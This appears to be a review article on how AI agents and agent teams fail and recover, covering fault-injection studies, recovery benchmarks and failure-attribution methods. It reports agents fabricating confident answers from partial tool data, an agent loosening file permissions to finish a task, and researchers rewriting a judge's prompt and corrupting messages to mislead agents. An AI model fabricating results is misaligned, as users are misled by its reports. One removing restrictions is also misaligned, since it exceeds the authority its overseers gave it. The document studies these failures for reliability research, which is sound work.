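An agent that cannot get the data it needs may still give a confident answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, using 30 tasks that involve real files, databases and a local web server. Every task has an alternative route to the right answer. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and together made 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

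Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known solution and classed it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported result stated as fact) or an honest failure (which includes giving no result). The table shows six of the nine fault types.

| Fault | Effect of retrying | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Still partial | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
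| Malformed data | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

"Fabricated" covers two different mistakes. An agent may invent a number that no tool returned, or it may treat incomplete data as complete. For example, an agent that receives half the rows of a sales table may add them up correctly and report $32,000 as the total when the true figure is $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this second mistake silent ingestion, and it probably accounts for many of the fabricated answers that agents give after receiving partial data.

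Researchers injected different tool responses at the same point in the task to separate the effect of a fault's content from the effect of its position. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when the result was empty, and 16.0% when told plainly that the data was unavailable. This supports the explanation that plausible data misleads agents more than missing data does.

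Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs with a persistent fault, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. However, partial data, the most misleading fault, produces no visible failure to retry, so runs with it mostly fall into the group with few retries. The comparison therefore doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication.

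DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of all faulted runs and fabricated an answer in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often, at 62.9%, but fabricated an answer in 19.0%. A benchmark that reported only correct answers would make the two models look similar, although Haiku misled the user more than three times as often. Llama 3.1 8B was correct in 18.9%, but it would presumably have failed some of these tasks even with working tools.

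Reasoning before acting reduced fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. An instruction never to make up data lowered the rate to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't follow such an instruction if it doesn't realize that data is missing.

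For some faults, an agent can also fix the environment the tool runs in. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of a file they could not read, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This repair was legitimate in the test, but in real work somebody may have restricted the file deliberately, in which case an agent that removes the restriction exceeds its authority. A recovery score based only on the final answer would still count this as a success.

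### Starting from a failed attempt

ToolMaze counts retrying, taking another route and justified stopping as recovery, but not undoing changes. An agent that starts with damaged files may have to undo earlier changes before it can make progress, and Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tests this situation. Letta, which develops agents with long-term memory, had GPT-4o mini attempt Terminal-Bench tasks, kept only the failed runs, and started other models from the files and settings those runs left behind.

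Five models averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to third, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but ranked first on Recovery-Bench. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task from a clean start.

The drop in the average probably overstates the harm from the damaged state. Keeping only failed runs removes the tasks that GPT-4o mini could solve, which tend to be easy. If GPT-4o mini solves 10 of 100 tasks and a stronger model solves those 10 plus 16 others, the stronger model's success rate falls from 26% to about 18% on the remaining 90, even from a clean start. A fair comparison would run the same 90 tasks from both the clean and damaged states. The change in ranking is better evidence that recovery is a separate ability, but it comes from five models, all released by August 2025.

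Letta also varied what the new agent learned about the failed attempt. Agents did best with only the damaged files, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. This fits the finding of Ganz and colleagues that a weak model's trace can hurt a stronger successor, since GPT-4o mini was weaker than the models that took over from it. Because a new agent takes over, Recovery-Bench measures recovery from another agent's mistakes. An agent that made the mistakes itself would normally see the full history.

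### From one agent to a team

In a team, an agent can correct its own error quickly and still be too late. If a lone coder wrongly records that its tests passed and corrects the record two steps later, the error probably has no effect in between. In a team, the checker may already have approved the patch based on that record, and the coder's correction doesn't by itself change that verdict. ReInBench's median recovery time of two steps doesn't show how often this would happen.

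Each of the four responses can also go wrong when an agent has a partner. Two agents may both retry a lost request, and if each creates its own identifier, the receiving system will treat the attempts as separate actions. Restoring a file can erase a partner's edits. An agent that takes another route may start work that another agent is already doing. An honest report of failure helps only if another agent reads and acts on it. The single-agent tests do not measure these problems or the effects of lost or altered messages between agents.

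A team may recover from problems that a single agent couldn't, because another member may have a working tool, a valid password or the missing data. A member that watches for errors could also help. Kaynar and colleagues had a second agent monitor the first, check its final answer against the tool results and tell it what to correct. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor normally stepped in only after a visible error. The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the agents it watched, so the experiment doesn't show whether equally capable agents would gain as much.

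## Recovery of a team when a member or a message fails

A team has more parts that can fail than a single agent does. A member may crash or run out of time, or it may keep working but return something wrong. Even if every member works correctly, a message between them may be lost or damaged. In the date repair, suppose the coder has to send the checker a report with its changed files and test results.

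| Failure | Example | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | The coder crashes before reporting | Nothing |
| Agent returns wrong work | The coder overlooks a file and reports that it is done | A normal report |
| Lost message | The coder sends the report, but it never arrives | Nothing |
| Late message | The report arrives after the checker's time limit | Nothing, then a report it may no longer use |
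| Stale message | The report describes an earlier version of the code | A normal report |
| Incomplete message | The test results are missing | A report that may look normal |

The checker cannot tell whether the coder crashed or its report was lost, because no report arrives in either case. If the report was lost, the coder can send it again, but if the coder crashed, another team member has to finish its work. Wrong, stale and incomplete reports are harder to deal with because nothing prompts the checker to respond.

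Unlike a lone agent, a team can reassign a stopped agent's work, ask a member to resend a message, or get the information from another member. The experiments below mostly test the last two. None shuts down an agent and measures whether its teammates take over. KC and Budathoki's takeovers come closest, but the researchers appointed the successor. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, also lists recovery protocols among what this research still lacks.

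Team members can also share a workaround. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a 2026 match between ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents and ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. A tool bug stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the bug and told each other how to get around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. This is an informal observation without counts or a controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence of how either model usually behaves.

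### How to inject a fault into a message

The largest experiment on lost and damaged messages comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They used 100 tasks from five sources: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, SWE-bench, and a set of simulated office work called TheAgentCompany. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, in one of three arrangements:

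- In Sequential, a Planner instructs a Worker, the Worker sends its evidence to a Verifier, and the Verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
- In Hierarchical, a Supervisor instructs one Worker, receives its evidence, and then checks it and decides.
- Flat is the Sequential chain with an extra link that takes the Worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

Flat here is therefore a chain with a bypass. It is not a flat group in the usual sense.

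A run with a fault has four steps:

1. The researchers choose the message to disturb. It can be a request for an action (labelled I2), an observation that comes back from a tool or website (I3), or the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it or decides (I4). They leave the first message of the run (I1) alone, because a fault there could prevent the team from starting.
2. A program intercepts the message after the sender has written it and before the receiver reads it. The program can drop or delay the message, replace it with an older one, remove part of it or change its meaning. It does not touch the agents' reasoning or their tools.
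3. The program compares the message sent with the message delivered, or checks the delivery log, to confirm that the fault arrived. If the run ended before the chosen message, the researchers exclude it from the analysis of faults.
4. They follow the affected information through the trace to see whether it changed what later agents did. The grader decides separately whether the task succeeded.

In the fault-free runs, messages pass through the same program unchanged, so any difference should come from the fault and not the added software.

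The main experiment has seven conditions. One has no fault, one has a lost request, and the other five have evidence that is lost, late, stale, incomplete or corrupted. Each condition was run on 100 tasks with three models, three arrangements and three repetitions, for a total of 18,900 runs. The planned fault occurred in 15,882 of the 16,200 runs that were meant to have one. Further experiments on network faults, other positions and protective measures bring the total to more than 29,000 runs.

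The network experiment shows why agents cannot easily infer a cause from a symptom. A fixed network delay appeared to the receiving agent as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Timeouts also had several other causes, including lost data and broken connections.

### Failed tasks and silent failures

Teams failed in 80.2% of runs after a fault was applied, averaged over three team arrangements. Sequential teams succeeded in 3.3% of these runs, Hierarchical teams in 3.2% and Flat teams in 53.0%, so the average depends on the mix of teams. It also includes tasks that the team would have failed without the fault. Among tasks that the team solved in the matching run without a fault, Sequential and Hierarchical teams failed 96.5 to 97.2% when a fault was applied, and Flat teams failed 36.8 to 61.6%, depending on the model.

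Zhou, Zhang and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued after the fault, without immediate rejection or termination, and then failed. About a third of all failures lacked complete records. Of the 8,335 that had them, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share of silent failures depended heavily on the kind of fault.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
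| Corrupted evidence | 26.3% |
| Stale evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

A run visibly stalls when evidence doesn't arrive, because the receiving agent has nothing to work with, but it can continue when the evidence is incomplete. Zhu, Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when a single agent's tools returned plausible but wrong data.

In one forum task, the fault removed three required fields from the Worker's evidence. The message was still readable, and the Verifier accepted it. The team's final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the grader also required the supporting evidence. So some of the failures in this study are correct answers that lack the required evidence. The missing evidence matters if someone has to check the answer later, but a user who only needs the answer would count fewer failures.

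### The second path for the evidence

Flat teams had a higher success rate than the other two arrangements, almost entirely because of one position. The table shows their lead.

| Fault | Flat's lead |
|---|---|
| Lost request (I2) | At most 0.5 points |
| Lost observation (I3) | At most 0.7 points |
| Corrupted observation (I3) | At most 0.3 points |
| Corrupted evidence (I4) | 41.3 to 42.3 points |
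| Lost evidence (I4) | 66.5 to 66.6 points |

The extra link carries a copy of the Worker's evidence from before the interception, so a fault at the handoff damages only the other copy. The bypass does not help if the request never reaches the Worker, because there is then no evidence to send.

Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the one position where Flat has a spare copy that the fault cannot reach. If most of them had hit requests, the three arrangements would have looked almost the same. The 53.0% result is good evidence that a spare copy helps, but weak evidence that flat teams tolerate faults better in general. It also shows little about how well the agents can recover on their own, because the designers supplied the spare copy beforehand.

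A second copy did not always prevent failure. When one copy of the evidence was incomplete, Flat teams failed 97.7% of the forum tasks and all of the SWE-bench and office tasks, even though the deciding agent had received the complete version over the direct link. That agent may have relied on the version the Verifier had approved. In a matched set of runs, moving from Sequential to Flat cut failures from 94.6% to 32.1% of runs, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%, and made up over half of the failures that remained under Flat.

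Teams without a second path sometimes recovered because they could gather the data again. On the shop's administration pages, agents gathered data in a loop, and Sequential and Hierarchical teams still succeeded in 34.7 to 75.9% of runs after losing an observation. In 110 such runs with DeepSeek, 82 teams later received another copy of the table they needed, and 74 of them succeeded. The 28 teams that did not receive one all failed. The evidence handoff came after the loop had ended. When the evidence was lost instead, no team made another tool call and none of these 110 runs succeeded. On the forum, SWE-bench and office tasks, these teams had no later chance to recover the data, and losing a request or observation always led to failure.

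Changing the model rescued far fewer failed runs than using the Flat arrangement. In 1,408 matched cases, a different model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, and the Flat arrangement rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. But the study included no frontier model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and a more capable model might notice more often that evidence is missing and ask for it.

### Asking again

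In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added two protections to the harness. One resends requests and removes duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, 72 succeeded with resending alone and the other 34 with checking alone. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, and checking raised it from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was incomplete.

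These rates come from faults that occurred once. The next table shows the results when the same corruption also affected later deliveries. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 18, first without protection and then with both kinds of protection.

| Deliveries affected | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| First handoff and repeat deliveries | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
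| Every path | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Requesting a message again helps only if the fault doesn't affect the new delivery. A second copy of a corrupted message contains the same corruption, so the team has to ask the Worker to check the source again instead of resending the message.

The final score may not reflect how close a team came to failing. In one part of this study, Flat teams without protection completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted wrong evidence. Checking removed these errors without changing the success rate. The harness performs both protections, so these results don't show whether the models would notice a problem themselves.

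### Fifteen kinds of fault in MAS-FIRE

Messages are only one place where a team can fail. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested 15 types of fault, eight inside an agent and seven between agents. They inject them by three methods:

- Prompt modification changes an agent's instructions or the user's task. It may give one agent two conflicting roles, tell it to trust a colleague unconditionally, or add requirements that cannot both hold.
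- Response rewriting changes what an agent has written before anyone reads it. It may remove a constraint from a plan, replace a fact with a plausible falsehood, or break the format of a tool call.
- Message routing manipulation leaves the content alone but repeats a message, returns it to its sender, or delivers it to agents that should not receive it.

The robustness score for a fault is the share of tasks that a team still solves with the fault, out of those it solves without it. Jia and colleagues tested three existing systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code by passing work through a chain of agents with different roles, and later agents can consult a shared pool of messages. In Table-Critic, a judge checks answers to questions about tables and sends faulty answers back for revision. Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, and was tested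 in a simulated web shop.

MetaGPT's chain was vulnerable to bad plans. When the injected plan could not work, MetaGPT's robustness score was 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic scored above 89% with both. MetaGPT handled missing information better. When a fault removed critical details, it scored above 90% because later agents could look them up in its shared pool, while Camel scored about 67%. When an agent had conflicting roles, Table-Critic scored 79.3 to 91.1%, Camel 61.1 to 69.9% and MetaGPT 24.0 to 31.7%. When the task was contradictory or vague, even Table-Critic scored only 16.7 to 40.5%, and MetaGPT scored at most 13.7%.

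These differences fit the idea that a loop with a judge catches errors that a chain passes on, but each system did a different kind of task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. A bad plan may do less harm when a system is answering a question about a table than when it is writing a program. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every arrangement the same tasks. Camel's scores are also less precise, because it solved fewer than 100 of its 251 tasks even without faults.

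MetaGPT scored above 93% on all three message-routing faults. These faults repeat or misdirect messages but don't make any disappear, so the team loses nothing it needs, and MetaGPT's software filters out the surplus. The scores are therefore compatible with the 80.2% failure rate in the message study.

### Four levels of fault tolerance

Jia and colleagues read the traces and sorted the ways in which teams coped into four levels, according to what made the recovery possible:

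- The mechanism level is the structure of the system, such as automatic retries or a loop that returns bad work.
- The rule level is fixed code, such as a filter for duplicate messages.
- The prompt level is the agents' instructions, which may keep an agent to its role when something confuses it.
- The reasoning level is the model's own ability to notice a contradiction or a false statement.

Each level is scored on three rates: how often it responded to a fault, how often its response removed the fault, and how often the task then succeeded. For faulty tool calls, the mechanism level responded in at least 85% of runs and its response always removed the fault, but the task success rate afterwards was in some cases only a little over 61%. As with single agents, the task can still fail after a local repair.

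A high response rate at the prompt level doesn't show that the agents noticed a fault. When a fault changes an agent's prompt, this level counts as responding in 100% of runs because the fault acts on the prompt itself. When the fault was an order to trust a colleague, the prompt level counted as responding in every MetaGPT run, but none of the tasks succeeded.

### GPT-5 and the order to trust a colleague

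In one MAS-FIRE result, a stronger model seems to have been easier to mislead. When the judge in Table-Critic received falsified reasoning from the agent that writes the answers, the robustness score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. Meiklejohn considers this the study's most provocative finding.

Jia and colleagues had first rewritten the judge's instructions, telling it to trust the other agent unconditionally and not to verify its work. GPT-5 complied, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the work anyway, which saved the task. Jia and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly. The result therefore does not support the conclusion that GPT-5 defers more readily to a faulty agent.

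The stronger model, GPT-5, did better when the agents had not been ordered to trust each other. When the researchers inserted false statements into MetaGPT's messages, the system kept 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. The task and system differed from those in the test with the order, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that GPT-5 followed the order more closely and was not otherwise more likely to accept false statements.

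Whether the judge should have disobeyed is also debatable. An agent that ignores a harmful instruction by accident may just as easily ignore a useful one, such as a ban on editing customer records. The practical lesson is to protect the judge's instructions from change, and perhaps to tell it when it may question them. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and DeepSeek-V3 is older, so the result may not hold for current models.

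### A faulty member in three kinds of team

Earlier work seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one member of a team unreliable and measured how much the team's score fell. They tested six systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on code, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging other models' answers.

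AutoTransform and AutoInject are two methods for making an agent in a team faulty. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's role so that the agent still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject doesn't change the agent but puts errors into its messages, by default into 20% of the lines of every message. The other agents are not told that a member of the team is faulty.

On a scale of 0 to 100, faults lowered the scores of hierarchical teams by 5.5 points on average, flat teams by 10.5 and linear teams by 23.7. The order was the same for both models and both methods, but the size of the differences is less certain. One linear and one flat system only wrote code, the task where faults lowered scores most (by 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation). This may have made linear and flat teams look worse, depending on how the researchers averaged the results.

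Hierarchical teams did best here and among the worst in the message study, but the two studies use the same words for different teams.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or Sequential | Each agent passes its work to the next | Each agent passes its work to the next |
| Flat | Agents send messages back and forth | A chain with a second link for the evidence |
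| Hierarchical | A top agent sees several agents' versions | A Supervisor depends on one Worker |

In each study, the best arrangement gave the deciding agent a second version of the information it needed. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's result to the top agent receiving several answers to the same subtask, which makes it more likely to recover from one agent's mistake. The Supervisor in the message study receives only one version, so it has no other to consult when that one is lost or damaged.

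The faults also differed and need different remedies. A second copy of the Worker's evidence is enough when the Worker is right and the message fails, but if the Worker is wrong, the copy repeats the error and the team needs another agent's independent work. In the date repair, sending the coder's report over two channels would protect against a lost report but not against a coder that had misread the bug.

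### Permission to object

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies for faulty members. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's role description that allows the agent to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. The table shows the results on 164 programming problems for Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

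| Remedy | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With AutoTransform, the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4%. The Challenger alone recovered 83%, which suggests that the agents could already detect many of the errors but had no role that let them object. The remedies hardly changed the score when there was no fault, though the Inspector uses extra computation because it reads every message. The tests covered only two systems and only code generation, on problems short enough for an inspector to read in full.

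Injected errors sometimes improved a team's work. In one run, an obvious injected error next to an existing one led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the coder fixed both. Subtle errors and false reassurances were more dangerous. In another example, the agents noticed a bug in a program but accepted the same program when it included a false comment that the bug had been corrected.

### Outvoting the failed members

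With more members, a team can simply outvote those that fail. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied teams of 10 to 20 agents running on Qwen2.5-32B. The agents answer a question separately, revise their answers twice after reading those of the agents linked to them, and then vote. In each round, every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer instead of a considered one. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

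R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

which is the average accuracy over all error rates as a share of the accuracy without errors. On difficult mathematics problems, their best designs scored 0.81 with ten agents and ten links and 0.85 with 20 agents and 60 links. The designs spread the links evenly, and the prompts warned agents to be wary of misleading answers from others.

The scores are high partly because random answers rarely agree. Suppose ten agents vote and each fails with probability 0.8. At least two of them still work in about 62% of votes, and two matching correct answers can beat eight scattered wrong ones. But if the agents all misread a bug report in the same way, they give the same wrong answer and the vote selects it. Voting also needs short answers that can match exactly, which software repairs don't provide.

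Dividing by F(0) can also favour a weak team. A team that scores 80% without errors and 64% on average has a resilience of 0.80, while a team that scores 50% and 45% has a resilience of 0.90 despite scoring lower on both measures.

ResMAS assumes that agents fail at random, but computer scientists also study Byzantine faults, in which a faulty member can do anything, including telling different colleagues different things. A classical result is that a group of n members can guarantee agreement only if fewer than n/3 are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of language-model agents often tolerate more faulty members than this limit allows, and work well with six "malicious" members out of seven.

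The malicious members in that experiment tried to answer correctly but ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the reliable member ran on GPT-4o mini. On the mathematics questions, the seven agents were right at least 62.9% of the time before they exchanged any messages. Even if the reliable agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least 57% of the time. The classical limit concerns guarantees against the worst possible behaviour, so results from a team with honest but weaker members don't contradict it.

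The experiment is more useful as a hint about how the reliable agent's position affects the team. In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which communicate only with it. On ten questions that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, the team reached the right result nine times with the reliable agent in the centre and once with it at the edge. On ten mathematics questions, the scores were nine and eight, respectively. Zheng and colleagues chose the questions because the weaker model did badly on them, and ten per set is very few, but the eight-question difference on the first set is hard to attribute to chance.

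## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

A team can outvote a faulty member without knowing which one it is, but other repairs work only if an agent first finds where the run went wrong.

Suppose the date repair takes 20 steps and fails because the planner misread the bug report at step 3. If the planner misreads such reports only occasionally, the team can start again without knowing the cause. A team that succeeds in 40% of its runs needs 2.5 runs on average to succeed once, provided the runs are independent and the team can reliably check whether each one succeeded. Starting again also works after a brief tool fault.

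Starting again doesn't help if the report is ambiguous and the planner always misreads it the same way. An agent then has to trace the failure to step 3 and change what the planner knows or does. A diagnosis is also useful when a run is too expensive to repeat, or when it has already had effects outside the team.

A team that wants to keep part of its work must resume no later than the step where the error entered. If it resumes at step 1, it repeats the two good steps before the error. If it resumes at step 12, the coder continues from the misread report and the repair fails again. The usual measure of accuracy counts naming too early a step and naming too late a step as equally wrong, even though only the second makes the repair fail.

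### The decisive error

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by a counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

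If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. In the date repair, the planner's misreading at step 3 is decisive if a correct reading would have led to a working patch.

The steps before t stay the same, but the definition is less clear about the steps after it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, because every agent acts correctly after the correction. If the agents instead continue as they normally would, the outcome may differ each time. A correction then changes the chance of success, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the mistake was decisive.

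### Two errors by different agents

The definition works poorly when two agents make mistakes in the same run. Suppose the coder forgets the second calling file at step 8, and at step 15 the checker skips the test that would have exposed the omission. Both errors are decisive, because correcting either one would have saved the repair. But the label names only the coder, whose error came first. A developer who follows that label might improve the coder but keep a checker that will miss the next mistake too.

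Now suppose that either error is enough to make the repair fail. The planner leaves the second calling file out of the plan, and the coder makes the function return an error message where the customer wants a blank value. If correcting one error leaves the rest of the run unchanged, the other error still makes the repair fail, so neither is decisive under the definition and neither agent gets the blame. If correcting an error also makes all later actions correct, the planner gets all the blame, because fixing its step also removes the coder's mistake.

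Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, adjust the definition for runs that no single correction would rescue, choosing the correction that would reduce the failure most. In one example, a team had to find the missing character in a short program. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and another agent invented an answer from them at step 12. The paper attributes the failure to step 12 because correcting either earlier step would have helped but not solved the problem.

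This rule needs a measure of partial success, because under pass/fail scoring neither correction in the date repair would reduce the failure on its own. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the single required cause with a set of plausible steps, each with a reason. A set is more useful to a team repairing its work when both errors need fixing, though somebody still has to decide which to fix first.

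### The 14 failure modes of MAST

A diagnosis can also name the kind of failure instead of where it occurred. The most widely used list of failure types is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Experts read 150 traces and grouped the problems they found, without starting from a fixed set of categories. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

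The result is 14 failure modes in three groups. OpenAI's o1 language model then used them to label the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

| Group | Examples | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% |
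| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking nothing, checking wrongly | 23.5% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all labels rather than of runs. Incorrect verification makes up 9.1% of the labels, but the share of runs that contain it could be much higher.

The mix of failures also depends on which systems Cemri and colleagues ran. Their frameworks include ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from 2023, with models such as GPT-4o. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a strong association between topology and failure mode in 851 of the traces. Agents in chains withheld or ignored information more often than expected, and verification failures were more common under an orchestrator. A collection with more chains would therefore have different failure frequencies, and this one contains no decentralized teams.

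According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of conversation history, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context. MAST is still a good checklist for reading a trace, but its frequencies aren't estimates of how likely a team with current models is to fail in a particular way.

### MAST applied to IT automation

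In February 2026, IBM and the MAST researchers applied the taxonomy to newer models. They labelled 310 traces from ITBench, in which an agent investigates faults in simulated computer services (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, 2026). Recall here is the share of the true causes that the agent found. The last two columns, from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), show how many runs contained incorrect verification.

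| Model | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Incorrect verification, failed runs | Incorrect verification, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. This fits TeamBench, where Verifiers approved about half of the submissions that the grader rejected. But part of the association follows from the label's definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has verified incorrectly, whatever made the answer wrong. Their article also lists incorrect verification both among the fatal flaws and among those a run can survive.

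Other modes were harmless. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs repeated steps, which is reasonable when an engineer has to check whether a service is becoming stable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that 91.2% of 500 successful debates between teams of agents contained at least one error, and that reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures (35%). Finding an error in a failed run therefore doesn't establish that it caused the failure.

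The ITBench traces come from an agent built with Codex and don't test teamwork. MAST can still assign them labels from its inter-agent group, because that group includes failure modes that a lone agent can show, such as a mismatch between its reasoning and its action. So a high count in this group doesn't necessarily mean that agents misunderstood each other.

### Who&When: naming the agent and the step

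Zhang, Yin and colleagues created Who&When to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It has 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and reasoning. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team for that particular question, and the rest come from Magentic-One. Traces from the assembled teams average about nine steps, compared with 52 for Magentic-One.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step in each trace. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then discussed these until they agreed. The researchers tried three ways of automating the work:

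- In the all-at-once method, a model reads the whole trace and names the agent and step.
- In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- In binary search, it repeatedly decides which half of the remaining trace contains the error.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step. On Magentic-One's longer traces, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

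Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step because there are fewer agents than steps. If the coder takes 12 of the 20 steps in the date repair, "the coder" is the right answer for an error in any of those 12. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy the coarser measure. A developer who knows which agent caused the failure can examine that agent's instructions, but a team that wants to resume its work needs to know the step.

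Some of the low step accuracy comes from uncertain labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Magentic-One cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine cases, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own error. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. In five, two agents were both at fault. For example, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting that the button was missing.

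GPT-5's answer matched the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. This gap may be exaggerated, because Ma and colleagues noticed the problem with the labels by comparing them with the models' answers, and a disagreement may have made a label look more doubtful. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces also rose from 6% to 24% when the prompt numbered the steps and included a short version of the annotators' guidance.

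### The best results in 2026

In the DCFA method, a model first lists small deviations in the trace, draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and picks a likely cause. It then examines the steps next to that one in the graph and estimates, without rerunning the team, how much correcting each would improve the final answer. The table compares step accuracy on Who&When for DCFA, the all-at-once method and ECHO, a 2025 method that combines several analyses of a trace into a joint verdict. Averages cover six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

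| Method | Assembled teams, average | Assembled teams, best model | Magentic-One, average | Magentic-One, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20.8% | 31.0% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 40.5% | 16.7% | 20.7% |
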